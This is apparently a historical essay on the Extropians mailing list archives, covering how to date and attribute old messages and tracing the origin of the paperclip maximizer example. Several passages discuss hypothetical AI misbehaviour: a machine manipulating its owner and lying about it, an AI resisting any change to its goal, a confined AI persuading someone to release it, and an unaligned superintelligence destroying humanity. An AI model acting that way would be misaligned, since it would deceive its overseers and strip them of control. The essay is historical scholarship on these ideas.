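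The most detailed discussion of how to control an AI is in the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August, in a message with a subject line about AIs as dangerous slaves. The digest's table of contents omits the message. Moravec had proposed a robot that felt good whenever one of its modules reported that its owner was happy. One subscriber asked who would train the module to judge the owner's mood correctly, and how anyone could give it a subtle enough idea of what the owner wanted.

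The August message agreed that the owner's happiness was a dangerous goal to build in, and favored a compulsion to follow orders instead. Some foolhardy owners might still order their machines to make them happy, but they could perhaps cancel the order before the machine did irreversible damage. The message also warned that a clever machine might manipulate its owner into giving the orders it wanted, and suggested that the owner regularly ask the machine whether it had done so. The owner could then let a harmless trick pass, and order the machine to ask permission before it used a more dangerous one again.

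That remedy is circular. The owner can trust the machine's answer only if it already obeys the order to be truthful, and that obedience is what the owner is trying to check. The author assumed that a robot would have hardly any interests of its own and so little reason to lie. But he accepted that an uploaded human mind would have its own interests, think faster than its owner and be under no compulsion to tell the truth.

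Another subscriber, whom he quoted, doubted that anyone could reliably build in obedience. The subscriber could easily imagine it in a machine that programmers designed in the classical way, but he thought the first AIs were more likely to come from uploading, or from neural networks developed partly through artificial evolution. Such networks would become intelligent because their makers rewarded independent thought throughout the system, which was hard to reconcile with rewarding servility. He also could not think how anyone would verify that the conditioning had worked. In response, the author suggested a hybrid in which neural networks would handle sight, balance and speech, but could communicate with one another only through a conventional logical program at the top. That program would give obedience priority over independent thought.

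The idea that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, by pursuing its owner's happiness too literally, had appeared on the list by the summer of 1993. Muehlhauser's timeline credits it to a 1947 story about robots that protect people by taking away their freedom. The doubt about verification is more specific because it depends on how engineers would build the machine. It would be worth searching for in More's other disks if anyone ever opens them.

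The *Extropians Digest* of 9 August has very little about AI. Two subscribers disagree about whether an odd participant in some online science forums is a person or a program. The rest covers physics, investment, intellectual property, the siege at Waco, and prices on the Hawthorne Exchange, a play market in which members traded shares in one another's reputations. One member worried that environmentalists were using the fear of runaway nanomachines to call for limits on nanotechnology research. Five digests from one summer are too few to tell which of them was typical. Moravec's chapter prompted much of the talk about AI in late July, and members may have said far less about it in other months.

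### Traces in other archives

Small parts of the private list survive in other people's archives. James D. Wilson, a subscriber in Honolulu, sent a count of the list's traffic to the Cypherpunks list in June 1994 under the name NetSurfer. The count, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson 1994), includes the addresses of the most active members. Max More wrote the most text, about 18 per cent of the total, and his address is again more@usc.edu. This independently confirms that the digests on Bishop's site went to him.

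It also came from an address at extropy.org. In July 1993, when the list was still running on a computer borrowed from the Free Software Foundation, Shapiro was planning to move subscribers to new software in batches of 30 or 40 a day and give the list a new address, probably at that domain. The list had moved by the time of Wilson's count, and it moved again to lucifer.com in 1996. Because the list changed machines so often, old messages were safer in a subscriber's mailbox than on the server.

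Wilson's figures are a poor guide to how much is missing. The count is headed 23 May to 3 June, which is twelve days, but its daily averages are correct only for seven. Even over seven days, 24 messages is only about three a day, whereas the digest of 17 July 1993 had 23 from less than a full day. Either the list had become very quiet, as Wilson joked, or the count left out most of the traffic. Multiplying the 1993 rate by five years would give a total several times larger than using the 1994 rate.

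*Extropy* magazine is a fuller record of the same years, and it had no rule requiring permission to read or quote it. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user who was mapping the history of the movement, pieced together most of the early issues, and Prisco's collection at Turing Church now has scans of all 17. The Internet Archive also has a scan of issue 10, from 1993. The magazine can be the better source for a priority date, because several people who argued on the list also published in it. For instance, Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993) appeared there in March, four months before subscribers discussed his chapter. It is worth checking the March issue before calling a July digest the first surviving mention of one of Moravec's ideas.

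The magazine contains finished articles, so it is a poor substitute for exchanges like the one about obedient robots, in which members tried out ideas and objected to them within days. Some issues also can't be searched for a phrase yet because, according to Turing Church, the scans are only pictures of pages that still need to be converted into text with software.

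## What a stored message can prove about date, author and context

A message in the archive is good evidence that its text reached the Extropians list. Its date, author and surrounding conversation still need checking, because several programs helped produce the page that people now read.

### Dates and clocks

The two copies of More's June 1999 message to Yudkowsky at diyhpl.us have different times as well as different file numbers. The monthly version has 21:48:52 MDT on 16 June, and the quarterly version has 20:48:52 -0700. MDT, US Mountain daylight time, is six hours behind Greenwich, and "-0700" is seven hours behind. Both times therefore convert to 03:48:52 on 17 June in Greenwich, so this is one message sent at one moment. Ignoring time zones also distorts the intervals between messages. Yudkowsky's outburst, which More was answering, has the time 05:57:07 -0500, or 10:57:07 in Greenwich,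 so More replied after 16 hours and 52 minutes. Subtracting the printed clock times gives an hour or two less, depending on the copy.

The conversion works only if the sender's program stated a time zone. In November 2000, E. Shaun Russell, who handled list approvals for the Institute, sent a message explaining the new rules for joining. The archive gives its time as 10:39:08 MST. A subscriber copied the message's header into a reply, which Atkins then quoted, and the copied header gives 10:39:08 with no time zone. The archiving software apparently added its own time zone. If Russell was on Pacific time, he sent the message an hour later than the archive page indicates.

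*Extropians By Subject*, the subject index for August 2000, contains a much larger error, an end date of 7 February 2036. Roy Fielding's 1996 correction to Hypermail's code, in *Re: Hypermail and leap year*, shows the earliest and latest dates as single program-wide values, so Hypermail seems to have kept one date range for everything it processed. The 2002 rebuild used a newer version. If that version worked the same way, one message with a wrong date was enough to extend the range shown on the index for a different month.

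The index's last date, 09:07:22 Greenwich time on 7 February 2036, probably came from a fault in setting a computer's clock. Computers that set their clocks over a network receive a count of the seconds since the start of 1900. The count has 32 binary digits, so it returns to zero after 2^32 seconds, at 06:28:16 on that day. Morriss, in a discussion of the network program Wireshark, quoted a 2006 standard under which low counts start again from that moment. Older software could jump to the same moment by accident. It subtracts 2,208,988,800 to get the usual Unix count from 1970, and if the time server sends zero, the result wraps round to 2,085,978,496, which is also 06:28:16 on that day. A computer that received a zero and kept running would have reached the index's last date 2 hours and 39 minutes later.

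This fits well but doesn't prove the cause. Another known fault fits badly. Kristol (1996) reported that hypermail 1.02 garbled the start and end times of archives after 29 February 1996 and gave the seconds as a large negative number, but the seconds in the August 2000 index are normal. The index page dates from 15 January 2003, so the message dated 2036 had arrived by then.

The sender's program writes the Date line, as a contributor to Mozilla Support explained, so the Received lines are a better check on the sender's clock. In the *Extropians Digest* of 9 August 1993, the times recorded by the sending machine and the first machine at the University of Southern California agree to within nine minutes when converted to Greenwich time. This confirms when the digest was sent, but not when members wrote the messages in it.

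The order of arrival helps to date those messages. One message in the same digest has the time 00:23:26 -0100, or 01:23 in Greenwich, but it comes just after a market report sent at 04:10. The writer was at MIT, where clocks were four hours behind Greenwich in summer. Reading 00:23 as MIT time puts the message at 04:23 in Greenwich, which fits its place in the digest, so the header had the right local time but the wrong zone.

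Order of arrival can also show when subscribers could read a message. An August 2000 digest includes one that a non-member in Melbourne sent on the evening of the 8th. It appears among messages sent more than 25 hours later, presumably because somebody had to approve it first. If two people stated an idea a day apart, such a delay could determine whether the second had read the first person's message.

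Some members worried about forgery. Spike Jones suggested in June 2000 that nobody should have to answer for an old post, since anyone could have added material to the archive under any name and with a false early date. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: PR disasters*, accepted the logic but thought it useless in a public quarrel, because outrage at an offensive post would outweigh any denial. Neither man gave an example of a forged post. It was easy to put a false name on an email, but much harder to backdate one convincingly, because it would arrive among messages from the wrong year and nobody would have answered it at the time. Replies are therefore the best protection against forgery, since an idea that several subscribers quoted and disputed within a few days is very unlikely to have been inserted later.

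### Who wrote the words

An archived message names its sender, but somebody else may have written most of the text. On 22 November 1996 Yudkowsky sent the list *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a private exchange with Tim Freeman, who seldom read the list. The archive names only Yudkowsky as the sender, but the message consists of four emails, two by each man. Freeman's first email has no ">" marks to indicate quoted text, because Yudkowsky pasted it in whole under its original date. In it Freeman argued that maximizing the probability of reaching the singularity mattered more than reaching it soon. Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable one.

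A program that attributes unmarked text to the sender would credit Yudkowsky with the more patient view, which he was rejecting. It would also date Freeman's argument 23 hours too late.

The number of ">" marks before a passage does not always show who wrote it. Freeman wrote that he feared people revived from cryonic freezing might find the world so changed that they could only be pets. This sentence appears unmarked in his first email, with one ">" in Yudkowsky's answer, and with one ">" again in Freeman's second email, where he quoted himself. Yudkowsky's reply that the superhuman minds of the future would be ethical appears directly below it in that second email, also with one ">". Only Freeman's phrases "I said" and "you said" show which man wrote which passage.

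Sometimes a message ends with an unmarked quotation. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, objected in November 2000 to the Institute's demand that new subscribers identify themselves. Assange (2000), in *Approval Procedure*, wrote that the policy rested on fear of retribution, then pasted in part of More's defence of it. The last lines, about "all we're asking of non-members", are More's. A search tool that displayed only those lines would make Assange appear to defend the policy he was attacking. The pasted header gives the time as 00:01:14 on 4 November, eight hours behind Greenwich, and the archive has More's original at 01:01:14 Mountain time. These are the same moment, so More's authorship of the quoted lines is certain in this case.

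Other subscribers used names to label quoted text and their replies. In a discussion of the Extropian Principles in July 1996, Rongey put "Robin Hanson:" above a paragraph by Hanson and "Kurt Rongey:" above his own answer, with no other marks on either. Software that removes quotations by deleting every line that starts with ">" would keep Hanson's paragraph and count it as Rongey's.

Forwarding and quoting can put a person's words under several other people's names. In August 2000 a subscriber forwarded an announcement of a new list about nanotechnology for vets. Hal Finney quoted it and asked whether plumbing and dentistry would get lists as well. The next day Case (2000), who was not a member, replied to a digest and left the whole digest below his reply. His message, *RE: extropians-digest V5 #219*, has one paragraph of his own, on faster-than-light travel, followed by at least 17 messages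 from 15 people. The announcement appears twice among them, so its opening sentence should appear at least four times in the archive, under the names of three senders who did not write it.

People changed names and addresses, so a search for only one of them may miss years of a person's early posts. A January 1997 message comes from "Natasha V. More (f/k/a/ Nancie Clark)", who announced the Institute's closure in 2006 under the name Natasha Vita-More. Max More used at least four addresses between 1993 and 2000.

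Pseudonymous messages are harder to attribute, since the archive may never have contained the evidence that would identify the writer. Under the rules of November 2000, non-members had to give the Institute a true name and a telephone number, but More told them that they could still post under another name and that only one or two officials would know who they were. In August of that year, subscribers had tried to identify an unknown poster and traced one of his messages to a computer at the Los Angeles Public Library. Smith (2000), in *Re: author identifiability*, pointed out that anyone could walk into a library like Houston's and use the Internet without showing identification. He then guessed that the poster was an enemy of More's, though the trace gave no evidence of this. A historian can still use a pseudonymous message to show that an idea had appeared on the list by a certain date.

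### How replies lose their threads

A reply should be read with the message it answers, but subscribers often changed the subject line as a conversation wandered, which can make that message harder to find. One thread moved from science fiction awards to an effect in perception to jokes about Yudkowsky, and by December 2000 its subject line was "HUMOR Eliezer, was Re: forward masking (was: Re: Hugos)". In it Emlyn, a subscriber, accused Yudkowsky of identity theft for using the name Eliezer Yudkowsky. The accusation makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier messages, in which several members pretended to be Yudkowsky.

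Evidence about the archive itself can also be filed under an unrelated subject line. More (1996), *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, replies to a complaint about the lack of technical discussion, and the start of that conversation is under the earlier subject line, "transhuman sex".

A reply without the "Re:" prefix can look like the start of a new thread. Hanson answered More's posting of the Extropian Principles on 26 July 1996, but his subject line has no "Re:". Assange dropped the prefix and most of the original subject in a reply. The August 2000 index also lists some replies apart from their threads because Scandinavian mail programs wrote "SV:" and Italian ones wrote "R:" instead of "Re:".

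This affects anyone who compiles a person's ideas from the threads that person started. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* uses this method for mailing lists, and warns that it will probably miss substantive posts elsewhere. It makes an exception for at least one reply, sent to another list in January 1999, in which Dai seems to have first proposed a theory about how observers should reason from their own existence.

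Programs can follow replies without using the subject line, because each email has an identification number and a reply normally cites the number of the message it answers. Pipermail, which runs the extropy-chat archive, relies on these citations. It was also meant to fall back on the subject line when a message had none, but *Question about pipermail archive threading* reports that a bug had always prevented this. Pipermail also looks for the earlier message only in the current volume of an archive, which usually covers a month, so a reply sent on the first of the month can lose its connection to a message from the day before.

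Private replies also break the chain. Suppose Bob posts to the list, Alice replies to him privately, and he responds on the list. His response cites an email that the archive never received. Warsaw (2006), in *Parsing and Rendering rfc8222*, quotes Mark Sapiro's description of this problem. Occasionally a private message reached the list by accident. Porter (1997), in *whoops (re: Re: Extropian Companies/etc)*, apologised for sending everyone an email meant for one man. Such a message may assume knowledge that only its intended recipient had.

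### What a search can miss

A keyword search can miss relevant messages because members in the 1990s often used words that have since gone out of fashion. In the exchange with Freeman, Yudkowsky considered and dismissed the idea that superhuman minds might kill people for their "spare atoms". The message is relevant to the history of that idea, but it contains neither "AI" nor "superintelligence". Yudkowsky's term was "the Powers", so a search should include that too. Searching for "AI" alone also brings in irrelevant results, such as the nightly price of a share called AI in the play market of 1993.

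Misspellings also make messages harder to find. The August 2000 index has both "Limits oftolerance" and "Limits of tolerance", as well as a thread on the "obsolesence" of intellectual property, which a search for the correct spelling will miss unless the messages themselves contain it. Searches for long phrases can fail because email programs broke lines at a fixed width. When Freeman quoted Yudkowsky's remark about the sun rising tomorrow, a line break and a ">" fell between "the" and "sun". A search tool may find the original and miss the quotation, depending on how it treats these characters. Searching for two or three unusual words is often more reliable than searching for a whole sentence.

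Kane's keyword tags have the same weakness. His clusters can group people who used different words for the same thing, but they are less useful for finding a passing remark. The exchange with Freeman also covers calorie restriction, cryonics and Bill Gates's money, but it has only one position on the map, so it could easily end up among the posts on life extension, where somebody interested in AI would not look. The site has no search by meaning across the whole archive.

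A null result, a search that finds nothing, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that *n* people mentioned an idea independently. Let *c* be the share of messages that the archives preserve, and *r* the share of true mentions among them that a search finds. Each mention then has a chance of *cr* of turning up, and the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *cr*)^*n*

If *c* and *r* are both 0.9, *cr* is 0.81, so the chance of missing a single mention is 0.19 and the chance of missing all three is 0.19³, or about 0.007. These values are illustrative, not estimates for the Extropians list. If old vocabulary reduces *r* to 0.5, the chance of missing all three rises to about 0.17.

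The formula also assumes that each mention survives or disappears independently, but the public archive lacks the list's first five years. If three people mentioned an idea in 1992, no search of that archive will find their original messages. Even the possibility that a whole period is missing raises the chance of finding nothing. If *c* and *r* are still 0.9, but the archive has either all three messages or none, with a one in ten chance of none, the chance of finding nothing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1^3, or about 0.1. That is roughly fifteen times the earlier figure.

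If the old privacy rule worked, members may also have been readier to try out strange ideas in the years that are now missing. In June 2000 a subscriber recalled, in *Re: PR disasters*, that early members had feared they would censor themselves if their words could be held against them later. This is a clearer reason for the rule than Freeman or More had offered.

A search can also miss every mention for the same reason. If everyone who discussed an idea in 1997 called superhuman minds "Powers", a search for "superintelligence" will miss all of their mentions, and three will be no easier to find than one. Quotations and duplicate copies do not count towards *n*, because they repeat an earlier mention. To estimate *r*, a researcher can read a single month in full, note every mention of the idea, and check how many the search finds.

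### Checking a claimed first mention

1. Decide whether the claim is about a word, a concept or a full argument, and write down the exact passage that is supposed to contain it.
2. Open the whole message in Dai's mirror or the raw data. Look for quotation marks, name labels, pasted headers and signatures, and find the original of anything the sender was quoting.
3. Convert the time to Greenwich time. Compare it with the messages that arrived just before and after, and with any replies. Ignore the date at the foot of the page.
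4. Read the rest of the conversation, including parts under other subjects and in the next month. Check whether the writer was proposing the idea, mocking it or answering somebody who had raised it earlier.
5. Search the earlier months for older terms, likely misspellings and the other names and addresses of people who might have written about it. Keep a list of the searches.
6. Look outside the public archive, in the 1993 digests, *Extropy* magazine and the books that subscribers were expected to have read.
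7. If nothing earlier turns up, call the message the first surviving mention, and give its sender, date and subject together with the list of searches.

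## Dating one idea by word search: the paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is easy to search for because "paperclip" is a rare word on a mailing list about the future. Several people have looked for the source of this famous example. The oldest message they have found in which an AI makes paperclips is one that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, a few months before Bostrom published the example in a conference paper. It is still unclear which of them thought of it first and what Yudkowsky meant by it.

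### Yudkowsky's post of 11 March 2003

The paperclips appear in one sentence, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected the hostile AIs he had been talking about to have "any of those qualities" except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He was evidently answering somebody who had listed qualities that would make such AIs less alarming, and intelligence was the only one he expected them to have.

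Later in the thread he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective, unalterably hostile and not sentient. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which has limits on computing time (*t*) and program length (*l*).

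Yudkowsky seems to have used "hostile" for any AI whose success would be fatal to people. He can't have meant that it would hate them, because he applied the word to a system that he said had no feelings. His post therefore contains the central idea of the paperclip maximizer, a powerful mind with a worthless goal and no malice. It doesn't explain how an AI would come to have such a goal, or why nobody could talk it into a better one.

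### Bostrom's paper

Bostrom used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), first to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One superintelligence might be content to serve humanity, with no wish to free itself, while another might have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal.

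He mentioned paperclips again when discussing the risks. He wrote that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and end up with a superintelligence that turned first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Between these two passages, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence would probably be powerful enough to defeat anyone who tried to interfere with it, and that it would keep its original goal. If its top goal is X, and it expects that switching to Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to switch. Bostrom meant this as reassurance, since an AI that began friendly would stay friendly, but the same reasoning applies to an AI with the goal of making paperclips. In his paper, the example is part of a full argument, which a critic could attack at several points.

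Bostrom presented the paper at InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. The paper went online between 29 July, when it is missing from the Wayback Machine's copy of his homepage, and 5 August, when it is present. Yudkowsky's post appeared 139 days before the conference began.

The current web page is labelled a slightly revised version of the printed paper, so Bostrom may have added the paperclips afterwards, though not in recent years. Copies of the web version from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical to one another. A copy on PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, still has the old web addresses in its references and has the same wording in both paperclip passages. The printed proceedings would show whether the paperclips were already in the paper when he submitted it.

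### Why a lead of a few months does not settle priority

The 139 days run from the day Yudkowsky wrote his sentence to the day Bostrom's conference opened. A fair comparison would use the day Bostrom wrote his sentence, which nobody has established. A list message reached its readers soon after its author finished it, but a conference paper had to go to the organisers first, usually months ahead. The organisers' deadline probably fell well before July, so Bostrom may have written the paper in the first half of 2003 or even late in 2002.

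Bostrom's reference list gives 2003 as the year of Yudkowsky's essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, but the essay is dated 15 June 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001). Bostrom may have put down the year in which he consulted the web version. If so, he was still working on his references after New Year 2003. He could have written the paperclip passages in the roughly ten weeks between then and Yudkowsky's post, in the several months after the post, or earlier, before he compiled the references. An old draft with a reliable file date, or the email with which he submitted the paper, would be better evidence than any further search of the lists.

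The two men also knew each other's work. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky a second time in the paper, for the AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person to release it, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. Since he acknowledged Yudkowsky on two points, he might have done so on a third, but people seldom footnote an illustration, and he may have forgotten where he heard it. On 18 September 2003, about six weeks after the paper went online, Bostrom was the guest in a live chat held by SL4, Yudkowsky's list. Either man could have heard the example from the other in an earlier conversation of that kind, and the list archives would have no record of it.

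Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been reading each other's posts on the Extropians list for years. In March 1999 a subscriber, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not see a self-improving AI caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) replied in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that if the AI would be even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless somebody had been wise enough to make it ethical. Yudkowsky had raised and dismissed a similar worry about "spare atoms" in 1996.

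The paperclip example combines two ideas. The first, that an AI might kill people because it had a use for what they are made of, was therefore on the list by 1999, in messages that a search for "paperclip" would not find. The second, that this use could be worthless, was not new in 2003 either, since the statistician I. J. Good had remarked on machines with pointless goals in 1970. The dispute between the two men may therefore only be about who chose paperclips to illustrate an idea whose parts both already knew.

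### Yudkowsky's recollections

Yudkowsky's best-known claim to the example comes from a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (Harris 2018), released on 6 February 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Harris asked whether Bostrom or someone before him came up with the thought experiment. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, but he said it could still be Bostrom. Someone he had asked about it had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea "plausibly originated". If it did originate there, Yudkowsky said, he was the first to say "paperclips".

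People who cite the interview tend to drop the conditions. Yudkowsky claimed to have been the first to use a word on one list, provided that the idea began on that list. A search of the list could support the claim that he used the word there first, but not that the idea began there, because the search could not show what Bostrom had on his own computer.

He also described the original exchange, in which somebody asked what right people had to constrain minds smarter than themselves, which would surely create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky sympathised with the feeling but thought it rested on a factual mistake. He recalled answering that the AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning a goal nobody chose, and that what best satisfied it would happen to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He chose paperclips because they would seem pointless even to somebody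 with a very generous view of what alien minds might value.

This recollection partly matches the March 2003 post, since in both Yudkowsky tells someone not to expect admirable qualities from a superhuman AI. But the surviving sentence doesn't mention a random goal or molecules. He may have been remembering a different message, or he may have merged the post with explanations he gave in later years, as people easily do with stories they have told many times.

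Yudkowsky believes there was a different message. In December 2018 he repeated on Twitter that the original idea was about a complete failure to align a superintelligence, which left it with a goal that looked random to us. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message in which he first wrote about losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with molecules shaped like paperclips. He thought he had sent it to an email list, probably Extropians or SL4.

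No such message has come to light. At the debate in January 2026, Yudkowsky still said only that he might have originated the example, and Sandberg made the same claim for himself. Yudkowsky would probably have been less tentative if someone had collected the reward.

The message is unlikely to date from the list's lost early years. Yudkowsky had the impression in 1999 that the list began in 1996, so he was presumably not a member before then. He may also have sent the message after March 2003 and may remember it as the first because it was the first to explain the idea properly. In that case it could be on extropy-chat, or it could have been lost in the break between the two lists in late summer 2003.

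### Michael Dickens's case for Bostrom

Michael Dickens, who writes on LessWrong, compared the texts of 2003 and concluded that Bostrom was probably the source. Bostrom introduces and explains the paperclips, while Yudkowsky mentions them without context, as if readers would know the reference. Dickens suggested that Yudkowsky might have been alluding to Bostrom's paper, and asked where the earlier thought experiment was if he was alluding to one of his own. He inferred that Yudkowsky's memory was wrong and that nobody had distorted the example, since Bostrom had meant it from the start as a story about programmers who make a mistake. He allowed that Bostrom might have misunderstood something Yudkowsky had told him privately.

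The challenge to produce an earlier text is fair, and nobody has met it. The argument from the casual tone is weaker. Subscribers did not need to know any thought experiment to understand a sentence about an intelligence that does nothing but make paperclips, and Yudkowsky may have chosen paperclips only because they are trivial. Nearly all subscribers would also have missed an allusion to Bostrom's paper, because the conference was more than four months away. To make that allusion, Yudkowsky must have seen or heard about a draft by 11 March, which is possible, but there is no evidence that he had.

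Someone who had asked Claude to research the question replied to Dickens with the conference dates and the homepage copies. The reply also reported that a search of both lists for paperclips had found nothing before March 2003. SL4 opened in February 2000, and its archive holds 21,302 messages. The first discussion of paperclips that the search found there was from June 2004, when members already treated the idea as established.

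The reply correctly concluded that the dates could not decide the matter. It added that the two men had used the same object to illustrate different failures, which was consistent with their having invented it independently. That is true but weak evidence, because one could equally have borrowed the other's example and changed its purpose. More importantly, the reply based its description of Yudkowsky's purpose on what he said in 2018. His 2003 sentence doesn't explain how the AI got its goal, so it can't be shown to differ from Bostrom's on that point.

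### Messages that the searches missed

The June 2004 date is at least four months too late. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (Yudkowsky, 2004), posted to SL4 on 15 February 2004, Yudkowsky argued with another subscriber, Keith Henson, about whether copies of one AI in distant parts of space would come into conflict. Both men quote an earlier message, according to which an AI could learn everything it needed for "transforming everything in sight into paperclips" without its goal ever changing. Henson doubted this. He thought that once the AI considered what paperclips were for, it might switch to plastic, then to report covers, which hold paper better, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic storage.

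Yudkowsky asked what any of that would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips. He added that anyone who wanted something else should of course not build "a paperclip optimization process". Henson had assumed that the AI valued paperclips for their usefulness, as people do. Yudkowsky replied that it valued the objects themselves, so discovering a better way to hold paper together would give it no reason to stop. He was applying Bostrom's argument that goals would remain stable directly to the paperclip example, only eleven months after the sentence of March 2003.

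The reason the search overlooked the message is unclear. The message contains the word "paperclips" several times, but it never uses the phrase "paperclip maximizer", and its subject line is about ethics and physics. Henson also wrote "paper clips" as two words, and a search of the older messages only for "paperclip" would have missed any subscriber who spelled it that way. The chance of missing every mention rises steeply as the share a search finds falls, so a search that missed a message this plain is poor evidence that no mention exists from before March 2003.

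The searches also left out at least one list where Yudkowsky was active. On 10 May 2003, two months after the paperclip post, he sent the same message to SL4 and to a list about artificial general intelligence, the AGI list. He was replying to Bill Hibbard's critique of plans by Yudkowsky's institute for a safe AI. So he was debating the goals of AIs on a list that neither the reply to Dickens nor the wording of the $200 offer covers.

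A search for "paperclips" would miss versions of the idea that use other products. In one argument with Goertzel, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that offers its programmer a greatly improved antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with protein synthesis. A year later in the scenario, the whole solar system has become computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. This outcome is as fatal as the paperclip factories.

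The same goes for an exchange from June 2002, nine months before the post. Eugen Leitl, a subscriber who wanted a ban on research into self-improving AI, wrote that any such AI would by default become a "Blight", the name of a destructive superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. He predicted that it would end local life "by side effects" and then spread into space. Yudkowsky rejected the word "default" in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He did not think it safe to assume that people clever enough to build a self-improving AI would get it wrong, though he agreed that a hostile one would mean extermination.

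Here Leitl warns that an AI would destroy everyone without intending to, and Yudkowsky thinks the danger is overstated. A historian who searched only for "paperclip" would start in March 2003, when Yudkowsky was already giving the warning, and would miss that Leitl had given him a very similar one the year before. Leitl did not say that the AI's goal would be trivial, so he has no claim to the paperclip maximizer as a whole, but he does have a claim to its frightening part, the unintended destruction of everyone.

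### A badly specified goal and an accidental one

People now draw two lessons from the paperclip maximizer. One is that programmers can specify the wrong goal and the AI can pursue it faithfully, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. The other is that programmers can intend a reasonable goal but the AI can end up with a different one, which is a failure of inner alignment. These terms came into use around 2019, so nobody on the list in 2003 could have used them to say which failure they meant.

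The accidental goal is harder to picture. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour, but they cannot directly see the goal behind it. Many goals might produce the same good behaviour during training, and the AI may end up with any of them. An AI that rewrites its own code could also damage its original goal. The difference between the intended goal and the actual one shows only when the AI becomes powerful enough to achieve its goal by other means.

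Yudkowsky's molecules belong to this version. On Twitter he described them as giving the most utility per gram, and rough arithmetic shows why size matters. Suppose the AI has accidentally ended up valuing every object of a certain shape equally, however small. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so if a thousand atoms are enough to make the shape, the AI can make 5 × 10¹⁹ objects from the same weight of material. It would have no reason to make anything that could hold paper. Since nobody asked for paperclips, the objects' resemblance to them would be a coincidence.

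In the podcast, Yudkowsky complained that the story had become one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He thought the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, and that nobody there would be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He saw the difficulty as giving an AI a particular goal at all, having it keep that goal, and getting it to act on the goal in the real world. That covers more than inner alignment, because the first step includes writing the goal down correctly.

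The factory story does not appear in Bostrom's paper, however. His programmers make a big mistake in designing a goal system and produce an AI that wants paperclips. He never wrote that they asked for paperclips, so his sentence fits an accidental goal as well as a foolish instruction. The only system known to have come up in the March 2003 thread is AIXI-tl, whose goal of maximum reward is part of its definition, and nothing in Hutter's design could replace that goal by accident. The texts of 2003 are therefore a poor basis for assigning one lesson to each man. Bostrom's paper leans towards a mistake in specification, and the post contains too little to support either reading.

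The difference affects how the disaster could be prevented. Bostrom suggested that people could reduce the danger from careless wording by asking a superintelligence to work out what they really intended. This is a sensible remedy if the AI is trying to do what they ask, but an AI that already has some other goal may understand their intentions perfectly and still not act on them.

It is still common to read the paperclip maximizer as an example of poorly specified AI. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, presents it as a thought experiment in which somebody gives a capable machine the single objective of making paperclips. According to Yudkowsky, this reading is a misunderstanding, but it has long been a useful illustration of a real problem, regardless of what he meant.

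### How LessWrong's wiki changed the origin story

Many readers learn the history of the paperclip maximizer from the LessWrong wiki, whose revision history shows three successive accounts. In the first, Bostrom described the idea in 2003. In the second, it came up in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. In the third, Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians list.

The early wiki credited both men. An older version, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, opened with Yudkowsky's much-quoted line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. The entry still had that name in LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* (2022). By 5 April 2023 it had become *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, about an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. The new name no longer suggests that somebody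 asked for paperclips. The entry was renamed close to the time of Yudkowsky's $200 offer in February 2023, but the revisions do not show whether one led to the other.

The first version of the origin is correct about the earliest known full argument but omits the post. The second relies on conversations for which the entry gives no evidence and which no archive can confirm. The third correctly credits Yudkowsky and the mailing list, but states that he first mentioned a "squiggle maximizer" there. In his message of March 2003, he wrote "paperclips" and mentioned neither squiggles nor molecules. Searching the archive for the wiki's term, "squiggle", would therefore miss the message.

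A historical note in the entry had a similar problem. It first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment. An editor later changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it, which is more accurate because the evidence is his own account from at least fifteen years later. The revisions to the *paperclip maximizer* page on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, show no further change to the account of the idea's origin.

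The rewriting was also incomplete. The entry no longer says that Bostrom described the idea first, but it still explains the AI's goal as increasing "the number of paperclips" and still quotes his words about turning the Earth and then space into paperclip factories.

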